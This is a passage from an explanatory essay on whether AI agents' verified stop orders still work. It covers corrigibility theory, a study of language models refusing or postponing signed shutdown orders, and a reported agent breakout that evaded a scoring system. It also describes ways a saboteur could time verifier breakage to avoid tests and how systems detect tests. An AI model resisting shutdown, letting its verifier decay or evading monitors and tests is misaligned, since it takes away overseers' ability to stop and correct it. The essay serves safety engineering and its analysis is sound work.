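Suppose the agent sent work to an outside service that won't list its pending jobs or block them. The service may have no jobs left, or it may be due to delete 10,000 records at midnight. No calculation can tell these situations apart from outside the service, so Zhu and Wang don't let the protocol report success just because enough time has passed or the agent has said that it stopped.

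The gateway study by Liu and colleagues shows how easily simpler checks can produce false confirmations. They constructed eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a revocation as complete once the relays had stored it was wrong in seven cases. Waiting for every gateway to confirm still gave five false confirmations, for instance because an action had already taken effect. Their full check, which also required evidence that no forbidden action had occurred during a fixed period, was correct in all eight cases. They chose the cases to expose such errors, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use.

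A false confirmation is dangerous because the engineer may stop looking for the problem. If the verdict is "indeterminate", she knows she must do more, such as disconnecting the outside service or making the database read-only. But one permanently unreachable service can keep the verdict indeterminate, and people who see it every day may start to ignore it. The message should therefore name the system that has not reported and the action the engineer can take. She should also block whatever she can without waiting for a verdict.

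### Cached permissions, on-site staff and emergency accounts

As with revocation lists, a verifier can keep working through an outage if it has its own copy of the list of people who may stop the system. Suppose it refreshes the list every hour and may use each copy for 24 hours. It can then work without the authorization service for at least 23 hours, far longer than the Google outage lasted. Someone who loses the right to stop the system is normally removed from the verifier's copy within an hour, but if the connection is down, they can cause false stops for up to a day.

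The copy can also pick up a bad policy. If a refresh would remove most of the names, the verifier should keep the old list until a person confirms the change. A refresh may also bring old information. *ARACDE* warns that one replica of an authorization service can give outdated answers while others already use a new policy.

Caching the agent's own permissions is much riskier, because it lets the agent keep acting after someone has revoked them. *Faramesh* allows caching only if the policy stays current. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organizations, allows a system to display old information during an outage if it marks the information as old. But the system should refuse or suspend a high-risk action if it can't confirm critical evidence first. A company could reasonably cache its list of who may stop the agent for a day and still require a fresh approval for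 every deletion.

People on site can act when every connection is down. At the Polish heating plant, staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff did this even though they first blamed a contractor for the failure and the attackers were still in the network. The wind and solar substations had no staff on site to step in. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a data-centre technician who is allowed to cut the power to certain machines without approval from the authorization service.

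The technician could misuse this power, or a stranger could phone and trick them into using it. The technician has to be in the building, which limits the damage to one site at a time. The company can limit it further by letting technicians stop machines but not restart them, and by giving them a number to call to confirm a phone request before acting on it. If nobody answers, they should still be free to stop a machine that is visibly causing harm.

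An emergency account is a login stored on the system itself, so it works without the central service. Engineers can use it remotely if some connection remains, but so can anyone who steals the password. In Poland, the attackers used accounts that still had their factory passwords. One of these accounts, called "Default", had permission to replace the software on the substation computers. CERT Polska also found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may give access to many sites. The attackers tried and failed to break into some operator workstations where the local administrator had a different password.

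Each system should therefore have its own emergency password, stored offline and out of the agent's reach. A second login factor makes theft harder, but it shouldn't depend on the central service, as a code sent by the company's log-in system would. Every use of the password should set off an alarm on site and over the network, and the company should change the password afterwards.

The account should have permission only to stop the agent, so that misuse can cause nothing worse than false stops. If it could also install software, as "Default" could, someone who stole it could replace the verifier.

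## Whether AI systems would interfere with verification

So far, the agent deleting customer records has played no part in the failures that keep it running. Certificates expired, clocks drifted and attackers cut connections while the agent kept working. But an agent that administers servers may have access to the clock, certificates or revocation list that its own verifier uses. Whether it would damage them, or leave them broken if they had already failed, depends partly on what it would gain if the stop order were blocked.

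### Why a blocked stop can serve a goal

Suppose an agent's objective is to move as many records as possible. It expects to move a million if nobody interrupts it, but estimates a 10% chance that the engineer will stop it halfway, which lowers its expected total by 50,000. Any action that rules out a stop is then worth taking if it takes less time than moving 50,000 records. The agent can have this incentive without fearing death or bearing the engineer any ill will.

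*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent with almost any objective has an incentive to avoid being shut down, because it can usually achieve more of that objective by continuing to operate. The argument applies to systems capable enough to consider disabling their shutdown code or talking people out of using it. Simpler programs stop when told because they don't consider alternatives.

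Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that having an incentive to interfere with verification doesn't mean an AI system will do so. An agent that would gain from weaker human control still has to find an action whose benefits outweigh its downsides. Those downsides could be very small if the verifier is badly protected. One wrong entry in its registry can be enough to break verification, and failing to maintain the verifier takes no effort.

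### Obeying every verified order

A designer might try to remove the danger by requiring the agent to stop whenever a stop order is verified. However, if no order is ever verified, the agent can ignore them all without breaking this rule.

Suppose the agent's tasks include renewing certificates, and the intermediate certificate used to verify stop orders expires on 1 March. The agent renews the certificates its own work depends on but not this one. In October the verifier rejects the engineer's stop order because the certificate has expired, and the agent keeps deleting records without ever having disobeyed a verified order.

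A ban on tampering doesn't help when an agent breaks verification by failing to act, because the agent hasn't tampered with anything. Investigators would also find it hard to tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one. Mozilla's staff, for example, accidentally disabled people's add-ons by letting an intermediate certificate expire.

Clark describes the extreme case as "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force", and argues that even a benevolent agent could bring it about. An agent that values human welfare has a reason not to hurt people, but blocking a stop order need not hurt anyone directly. The signers who can order a stop are also few. If the agent's objective adds up the welfare of a million customers, five signers are 0.0005% of the total, so even serious harm to them would barely affect the agent's calculation. The argument assumes that the agent considers its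 goal settled and sees no benefit in correction. An agent that expects correction to be useful has a reason to keep the signers able to act.

### The corrigibility conditions

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They give four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
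3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

The rule about verified orders covers only part of the first condition. Under the third condition, the agent would renew the certificate or warn the security office in February. Under the fourth, it would make sure the agent it creates to remove duplicates also accepts the engineer's orders.

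A verifier should usually report a fault rather than repair it, because an agent with enough access to restore a trust anchor could also replace it. Write protection is meant to prevent that replacement.

It is much harder to build an agent that meets these conditions than to write them down. Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of simply penalizing an agent for blocking its shutdown button, because a capable agent would then search for ways of blocking it that the penalty did not cover. They examined a more careful method, which gives the agent a normal objective, U_N, until someone orders a stop, and a shutdown objective, U_S, afterwards. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by preventing the order. If it scores too high, the agent gains by provoking one, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A correction, f, removes the difference for each action a:

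f(a) = E[U_N | no stop; a] − E[U_S | stop; a],

where E stands for the score the agent expects on average. The agent receives U_S + f(a) if an order arrives, so its expected score is E[U_N | no stop; a] whether or not that happens. It will no longer give up any part of its normal objective to make a stop less likely.

An agent built this way has no reason to attack its verifier in order to stay on, but it also won't give up anything to keep its shutdown mechanism working, because U_S has dropped out of its expected score. Soares and colleagues proved that it will choose an action for even a tiny gain under U_N, however badly that action damages its ability to shut down. If renewing the certificate takes one second that the agent could spend moving records, it lets the certificate expire.

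### Agents that protect their shutdown mechanism

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributed part of this result to a simplification in the model, in which nothing could change the agent's objective. Holtman instead made the objective part of the simulated world, so that the agent or something else could alter it. The agent then had a reason to protect its objective, including the part that made it accept correction, because a successor with a different objective would usually act in ways that scored worse by the current one.

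Holtman simulated an agent running a car factory, where people could press a button to end the production of petrol cars. In one set of runs, the agent could also press the button itself or disable it. It did neither when doing so cut production in that time step by 1%, but was willing to do either when doing so raised production by 1%. Even a small side benefit could therefore determine whether the agent interfered with the button. A verifier should be set up so that an agent short of disk space, for example, gains nothing by deleting the verifier's revocation list.

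The simulated agent also neglected maintenance. It let a fault disable the equipment it would need after the button press, because preventing the fault would have meant giving up one car. Holtman then added a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer carry out its shutdown objective to a minimum standard, and the agent gave up the car. This led Holtman to propose a further condition for corrigibility, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators that shutdown depends on. Those sensors would include a verifier for stop orders.

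Holtman also suggested a stop button that relies on a control centre regularly sending the agent signed permission to continue. The agent treats a missing message as an order to stop. Broken verification would therefore stop the agent, so even an agent that pursued only its task would benefit from keeping the verifier working.

The proofs assume that no force is strong enough to corrupt the agent, but in Holtman's simulations, the agent accepted an outsider's offer of six extra cars to remove its safety correction. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its objective, the offer had to reach about 5,000 cars. However, a penalty that large may lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers, and it lets an attacker extort small payments by threatening to alter the agent.

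*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents whose designers made a mistake in the objective. In Carey's examples, an agent has a 10% chance of carrying a sign error that makes it value a harmful outcome. Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown instructions gives the human an expected result of 0.9 points. Carey then adds a second route to the harmful outcome, which bypasses the only state in which shutdown is possible. The faulty agent takes that route, and the expected result becomes negative again.

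Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to check rigorously. The agent should have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the designers have got much of the rest of the system wrong. Write-protected trust anchors would stop an agent from changing one part of such a module, but they wouldn't give the agent a reason to report an expired certificate.

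### When an agent prefers to keep its off switch

These incentives change if the agent is unsure what its goal should be. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

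Suppose the agent thinks deleting a batch of records has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the engineer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average. If the agent waits, and she stops it only when the deletion would be harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Disabling the switch would lose 4 points, because the agent would act without her judgement.

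People make mistakes, however. If the engineer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

6 − 10e

points, so it remains the best option as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. The agent's uncertainty matters just as much. If it is certain that the deletion is worth 10 points, waiting is worth 10 − 10e, and any chance of a mistake makes it better to bypass her.

The result also requires that the engineer's decision be the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs to know and then deciding for itself. Making an agent less confident than its evidence justifies also makes it less useful, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the agent had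 more actions to choose from.

Carey objects that the result holds only if the designers have described the agent's uncertainty correctly. A stop order is most useful when they have made a mistake, and the same mistake may remove the agent's reason to obey.

Where the conditions do hold, the agent should also prefer a verifier that works, because it lets the agent distinguish a genuine stop order, which reflects the engineer's judgement, from a forged one, which is no more informative than a power cut. Such an agent would have a reason to report an expired certificate even without being told to. But this theory doesn't establish which kind of agent today's language models resemble.

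### Seven models and 63,000 signed stop orders

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models stop when they can check that an order is genuine. They cut off records of agents at work partway through, inserted a stop order and looked at what the model did next. The records came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three datasets: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding assistants). With seven models, six wordings of the order and ten positions in each record, the design called for 63,000 trials.

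A separate program, the controller, signed each order with a new Ed25519 key. The instructions had already given the model a short code identifying that key. The model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse it or ask the controller to check the signature. After a successful check, the model still had to decide what to do.

Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed the stop, refused it or tried to continue its task. Across all seven models, the non-compliance rate was 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They separately counted replies that contained neither a stop nor any work.

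The noncompliance rates behind these averages varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every dataset, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with published weights, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Qwen's rate also varied with the wording of the order. On Terminal-Bench 2, it did not comply with 27.5% of the orders that cited a production incident, but with only 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, its rate was highest, at 18.2%, for the plainest wording, "Stop now, please".

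Models sometimes failed to comply with a stop order even after it was verified, so an agent can keep running without a broken verifier. Based on the published percentages, this happened with about 0.3% of verified orders on SWE-bench, 0.9% on Terminal-Bench and 1.1% on SWE-chat. In one case, a model called Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted".

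The rates were worse for orders without a successful check, at about 2%, 6% and 2% on the same datasets. For Qwen on Terminal-Bench, the rate was 1.8% after a successful check and 28.7% otherwise. However, the models chose whether to check, so a model already inclined to dismiss an order may not have checked it.

### Doubts about authenticity

A second AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. The percentages below leave out the less common reasons.

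| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Most of the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. Roughly nine responses across SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench cited a failed check, but no check that the controller ran there had failed. If the log had recorded only the model's explanation, an operator would have looked for a fault in a working verifier.

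These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be what caused their behaviour. But if a model already ignores some genuine orders because they look false, a damaged verifier that wrongly reports a bad signature would give it a much better reason to do so. The model could then block a genuine stop while following its instructions in good faith.

### Runs without the signature check

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the six orders as plain text, with no trusted operator named and no way to check who had sent them. These runs used one position for each task and wording, which gave about 300 responses from each model on each benchmark. In a separate test, they hid stop orders in files and query results that the models read while working. Obeying a planted order was a mistake because it came from the data, not from an operator.

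The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Non-compliant, with check | Non-compliant, without check | Stopped, with check | Stopped, without check | Planted orders obeyed, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
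| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% with the check to 23% without it, but these figures aren't fully comparable because replies that contained neither a decision nor any work counted as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. The share of responses that stopped is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 94% to 77% for Fable 5. Averaged over the seven models, non-compliance rose from about 4% to 17%, while the share that stopped fell only from about 90% to 83%. DeepSeek, by contrast, stopped far more often without the check.

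The runs with the check differed from the others in more than the signature. Their instructions named a trusted operator, and every order included a reminder that the model could verify it. Either of these could make a model take an order more seriously, even if it never verified the order. The comparison therefore supports using the whole arrangement with most of these models, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from verification.

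Models can also make the opposite mistake and obey a planted order. Gemini obeyed 26 of 32, although it was among the most reliable at obeying genuine orders. Qwen ignored every planted order, but also almost half of the genuine ones. A model that can't tell who sent an order tends to either obey planted orders or ignore genuine ones. A signature check ought to help with both problems, but the researchers didn't repeat the planted orders with the check available.

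### What nobody seems to have tested

Biyani and colleagues did not test corrupted verification. Every check that the controller accepted on the two benchmarks returned "verified", so no model had to decide how to respond to a genuine order that failed verification. The controller also ran outside the agent's reach and blocked commands the agent issued for its task, so no model could damage, neglect or repair the check. As the researchers acknowledge, an agent that manipulated people into never ordering a stop would have scored as fully compliant.

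In other tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. That makes interference with verification more plausible, but a model might treat an expired certificate differently from a shutdown mechanism. A brief search of preprints found no experiment on corrupted verification, though it could easily have missed one.

In one experiment, researchers could give an agent a routine maintenance job on a test system where it would find a warning that the certificate for stop orders was about to expire. They would record whether it reported the warning, renewed the certificate or did nothing. They would also need to run the test with a certificate that looked equally unimportant but was unrelated to shutdown, because an agent that neglects both is probably careless. In a second experiment, they could have the system return "invalid signature" for a genuine stop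 order and record whether the agent paused to ask a person.

### The sceptical reading

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that either the theory or the experiments justify strong conclusions. An agent may have several goals at once, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on might help with one goal and conflict with another, so whether the agent prefers to stay on overall depends on how it weighs them. The example of the agent that cares only about moving records omits these competing goals.

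Thorstad also examined a leading study of shutdown resistance in thirteen models. The study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. When another team clarified the instructions further, the resistance disappeared in the three models it tested. On this reading, many of the models were confused about which instruction should take priority.

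Some of the results in *ShutdownMod* fit that explanation. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that received a label, the model accepted the order but chose the command for postponing a stop, apparently to comply. In others, the model took a warning about the token budget as a reason to hurry. The test situations were also artificial. Two other AI models rated how likely the transcripts were to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave average scores of 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Systems may behave differently when they recognize a test.

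Confusion is a less worrying explanation than a plan to avoid shutdown, but the engineer is losing records either way. The explanation does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding but probably wouldn't remove a real incentive. Thorstad also sets aside the conditions about repairing and preserving safety measures, so this criticism leaves open whether an agent would let a verifier decay.

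One incident outside staged shutdown tests points to a real risk. Perez describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out onto the internet in July 2026, during an internal test with reduced safeguards, and tried to evade the software that was scoring their work. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. Investigators thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check stop orders, but the agents were working against a component meant to judge them, apparently in pursuit of their assigned task.

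One incident isn't enough to estimate how often deployed agents interfere with verification. Researchers would also need to know how many agents had the access to do so, how many verifiers failed, and which of those failures the agents caused. These figures don't appear to exist. The rates in *ShutdownMod* aren't a substitute, because they measure how models respond to an order that arrives with a working check.

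A company can reduce the risk without knowing how often agents would interfere. If other staff or software maintain the verifier, the agent can't break it through neglect, and write protection gives the agent much less opportunity to damage it. This is somewhat less convenient, since an agent that already renews every other certificate could easily renew the verifier's too.

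## Testing whether a stop order would still be accepted

Keeping the agent away from its verifier makes sabotage less likely, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the verifier works today. A verifier that can no longer accept genuine orders can still run, answer status queries and reject forgeries. Fernandez's verifier rejected all 1,800 bad messages in one set of trials, but a broken verifier that refused everything would have done the same. The difference would show only when someone sent a genuine order, which may not happen for months.

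Engineers call this a hidden failure. It doesn't interrupt any work, so the company has to go looking for it.

### Proof tests in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency equipment. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to these plants' safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A valve that should cut off the fuel may stand open for years and seize up without anyone noticing. The safety standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, therefore rely on proof tests, which are periodic tests for hidden failures so that they can be repaired before an emergency.

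The standards measure how well this works by the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment fails when an emergency calls for it. Suppose that hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and that a test every T years finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the chance that the equipment has failed is zero. It then rises in nearly a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. An emergency can come at any time in between, so the average is half of that:

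average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

A verifier that develops one hidden failure every ten years has a λ of 0.1. With yearly tests it would refuse a genuine order 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, of the time. Weekly tests bring this down to about 0.1%. (The straight line is a simplification, but the exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8%.)

The formula assumes that repairs take no time. If they take three days, the verifier is also out of action for those days, which adds λ × 3/365, or 0.08%.

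| Time between tests | Genuine orders refused, instant repair | Genuine orders refused, three-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 5.1% |
| Three months | 1.25% | 1.33% |
| One month | 0.42% | 0.50% |
| One week | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| One day | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Testing daily instead of weekly helps little if a repair still takes three days. But a known failure is less dangerous than a hidden one, because the engineer can plan to cut the power instead of relying on the stop order.

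The rate of 0.1 is an assumption, and a company's own tests will take a long time to confirm or correct it. If 52 weekly tests all succeed, the company can be 95% confident only that the verifier refuses fewer than about 6% of genuine orders. The company would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row to show by testing alone that the verifier refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

### Faults that do not arrive at random

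Certificates expire on a date set years in advance, so a constant failure rate doesn't describe them as it does rust or disk wear. If the intermediate certificate expires on 1 March, a test on 28 February will succeed, but every order the next day will fail. The company can detect this fault in advance by running a copy of the verifier with its clock set 30 days ahead and sending it a test order dated to match. Such a test would have warned Mozilla a month before its certificate expired.

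The formula is even less suitable when an adversary breaks the verifier. The 0.1% in the table averages over failures that begin at random moments, but an adversary can choose the worst moment. Suppose the company tests its verifier every Monday at noon and someone breaks it at 12:05. The verifier then rejects every genuine order for almost a week. The relevant figure for sabotage is the longest time the verifier can go untested plus the time needed to repair it.

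Even the longest gap between tests gives only limited assurance. A saboteur who decides when the emergency starts can break the verifier ten minutes beforehand, which no practical test timetable would catch. One who knows the timetable can repair the verifier each Monday morning and break it again that afternoon, so every test succeeds.

Random timing makes the second trick risky. If the company runs one test at a random moment each day, a saboteur who breaks the verifier for six hours has roughly a 25% chance of being caught. With a test at a random moment in every hour, six hours of sabotage would always be caught. Picking one moment in each hour also limits the gap between tests to two hours, or to two days if the tests are daily. The timetable has to stay on a machine that the agent can't read, or the agent could time its sabotage to avoid the tests.

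### What each kind of test covers

The quickest test checks the signature on a message signed with the engineer's key against the public key in the verifier's record. It takes a fraction of a second and would have revealed the wrong entry for Alice in Fernandez's registry, but it leaves out the other five checks.

For a fuller test, the engineer signs a complete test order and sends it over the usual network. The verifier puts it through every check, including the query to the authorization service. If the order passes, the verifier returns a signed receipt instead of halting the agent. The receipt should include the order's identifier so that nobody can pass off an old receipt as a new one.

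The most thorough test is an actual shutdown. A company that runs a hundred copies of an agent can send a real stop order to four of them, check that they halt, and restart them.

| Part of the path | Signature check | Test order | Real shutdown of a few machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer's key and the verifier's record of it | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Certificates, freshness and authority | Untested | Tested | Tested |
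| Network between the engineer and the verifier | Untested | Tested | Tested |
| Link from the verifier to whatever halts the agent | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Whether the agent, its sub-agents and its queued jobs stop | Untested | Untested | Tested, if someone looks for them |
| Verifiers on the other machines | Untested | Tested, if each one receives an order | Untested |

The last row is a reason to keep using test orders even in a company that can tolerate real shutdowns. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four gateways had current information and four had outdated information, so a test on one of the first four would have found nothing wrong. Stopping four different machines each week covers a fleet of a hundred in 25 weeks. A fault that all the machines share, such as an expired intermediate certificate, would show up in the first week, but a wrong clock on one machine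 could go undetected for almost six months.

Failures that a test cannot detect soon account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose weekly test orders can find four-fifths of the hidden failures, and only a yearly real shutdown finds the rest. With λ at 0.1, the failures that test orders can find contribute 0.8 × 0.1 × (1/52) / 2, or 0.08%, and the rest contribute 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 1%. Sending test orders daily would hardly change the total of 1.08%, but carrying out the real shutdown monthly would cut it to 0.16%.

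Each test checks only the keys used to sign it. If the same engineer signs every week, the tests won't reveal whether a colleague's key has been lost. The signers should therefore take turns. If a stop order requires three of five signatures, two tests can cover all five keys.

### How launch crews check a rocket's destruct system

Launch ranges have decades of experience with a stop command that must work the first time. Many rockets carry a flight-termination system, which destroys the vehicle or cuts its thrust if it heads towards people. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground sends a coded radio command, and receivers on the rocket decode it and fire explosive charges. US launch rules call for a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for systems whose failure could do the most harm. Demonstrating that through launches alone would take about 3,000 of them without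 a failure, so the evidence comes mostly from design analysis and tests of individual parts.

Before launch, crews can send the receivers the actual destruct command. During this test, either a safe-and-arm device blocks the path to the explosives, or instruments replace the detonators and measure whether the firing current arrives. During the flight, the receivers report their signal strength and condition by radio, so the safety officer can see a weakening link before needing it.

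The block comes after the receiver, so the receiver handles the same command in a verifier's test as it would in an emergency. The verifier also continues to get the reports between tests, although a strong signal shows only that a command could arrive, not that the receiver would accept it.

The explosion is the one thing crews can't test on the launch pad. SpaceX's first full Starship test flight, in April 2023, used an autonomous system that determines on board when to fire. The system fired its charges after the rocket began to tumble, but the rocket held together for roughly another 40 seconds. A company that only sends test orders runs a similar risk, because the verifier may accept the stop order while the agent takes far too long to stop.

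### Systems that recognize a test

A test order is useful only if the verifier would treat a real one the same way. If test orders contain a field marked "test", changing one line of software can make the verifier accept those orders and refuse all others. The weekly receipts would then arrive on time for years. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had done something similar with its diesel cars. The cars' software switched the pollution controls fully on when it detected a laboratory emissions test, then turned them down on the road.

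Ordinary faults, such as an expired certificate or a wrong clock, affect test orders and real orders alike, so a marked test order still reveals most of them. The objection matters if somebody has tampered with the verifier, or if the agent makes the final decision itself. Such an agent may also recognize a test by its circumstances, as the high evaluation ratings for *ShutdownMod*'s transcripts suggest.

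One option is to make test orders identical to real ones and keep the difference outside the order, as the launch crews do. The verifier would pass every accepted order to a separate relay that cuts the agent's power. Before a test, the company would send the relay a signed hold notice naming one order, and the relay would record that order without acting on it. The verifier would not receive the notice, so it could not distinguish test orders from real ones.

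The hold notice creates a new way to block a stop. A forger could issue one for a genuine order and keep the agent running, so a notice should require as many signatures as a restart, apply to a single order and expire within minutes. If the notice goes missing, the relay should carry out the stop, because a false stop does less harm than a blocked genuine one.

People can also forget to undo what they did for a test. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, two valves that should have let emergency water through to the steam generators were closed when the accident began. Staff had closed them for a routine test two days earlier and had probably never reopened them. The operators took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed. A hold that expires by itself guards against this better than a checklist does.

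Actually shutting the agent down in a drill is another way around the problem of recognition. An agent that recognizes the drill and wants to pass it still has to stop, which is what the order required. But it could still behave well in drills and resist in a real emergency, when the circumstances look different. If drills were always held on quiet Sunday mornings, the agent could easily tell them from emergencies, so some should take place in the middle of important work.

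The company can further blur the distinction between tests and real orders by using signed stop orders for routine work. Its agents already have to stop for software updates and hardware changes. If staff use the emergency path for these stops instead of a separate maintenance command, every update becomes a test with real consequences, at almost no extra cost. The verifier also receives genuine orders regularly, so a failure can't go unnoticed for as long.

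### Unannounced drills and their cost

Unannounced drills test whether people can act in a hurry, which planned shutdowns don't. The engineer on duty is told only that an agent is misbehaving and must be stopped. She may find that the reserve key is in a safe whose combination nobody remembers, or that the second signer doesn't answer the phone at night. These failures block a stop order just as a bad certificate does, and automatic tests don't find them.

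During a surprise drill, an engineer who believes the emergency is real and sees her stop order fail might cut the power to a whole data centre. Somebody who knows about the drill should therefore be watching and able to call it off. Frequent drills can also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another exercise, so the rule should be to stop the agent before checking whether the alarm is a drill.

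Each real shutdown also costs money. The earlier example put the cost of a needless stop at $10,000 and of a blocked stop at $2 million. Suppose an emergency happens once a year, λ is 0.1, and the company tests only by shutting the agent down n times a year. Its expected yearly cost in dollars is

10,000n + 2,000,000 × 0.1 / (2n) = 10,000n + 100,000/n.

The total cost is $110,000 with one shutdown a year and reaches its minimum, about $63,000, with three. Weekly shutdowns would cost more than $520,000, nearly all of it for the drills. If weekly test orders already find four-fifths of the failures, the second term falls to 20,000/n, and one or two real shutdowns a year are enough. The calculation assumes random faults, so a company that fears sabotage has reason to run more shutdowns than this.

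Companies may be reluctant to run drills. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. A drill has the same costs without an emergency to justify them. Companies may well settle for the signature check, which is an argument for legally requiring them to test.

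### What the law requires

The "stop" button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to provide a stop. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the stop will have to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that the technical documentation must assess the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, and that the instructions must explain them to the organization using it. Article 9 also requires high-risk systems to be tested against the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, before sale, so a provider has to show at the outset that the stop works. Article 14 sets no timetable for testing it again, and the original test result would stand even if a certificate expired two years after the sale.

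U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that Congressman Lieu announced, requires a company to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown. If the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a shutdown, the company must confirm that it has carried it out, and the Secretary must then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill does not require a test before a shutdown is ordered. A regulator could argue that a company with a broken verifier has failed to "maintain" the capability, but might learn of the fault only when the order failed.

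Under another clause, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests, finds a fault and repairs it, which is sensible when the penalty can reach $2 million a day. But because the 30 days begin only on discovery, a company can avoid the deadline by never testing. Requiring a test every month or quarter would close that gap. The Secretary could perhaps add this requirement through the yearly rules or the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill provides for. The bill was still in committee when Hall wrote in September 2026.

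California has moved closer to requiring a test. On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he asked them, among other things, how to require a kill switch, an idea in a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order itself does not require developers to build or test anything.

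The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them as calling for "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down, and for state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists a more specific proposal to make developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This is the only American proposal described here that would make a company prove the stop works before an emergency. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

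Perez's survey of forty instruments suggests that most governments have not yet addressed testing. Of the seven instruments with binding stopping requirements, only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The survey sorts the requirements into powers to order a halt, duties to carry one out, and duties to build in the capacity to halt. It has no category for testing, so it can't show how many instruments require tests. As Perez describes them, the Korean law lets government agencies demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm, and the Vietnamese law requires developers to respond to a serious incident, for instance by suspending the system. Neither description includes a regular test.

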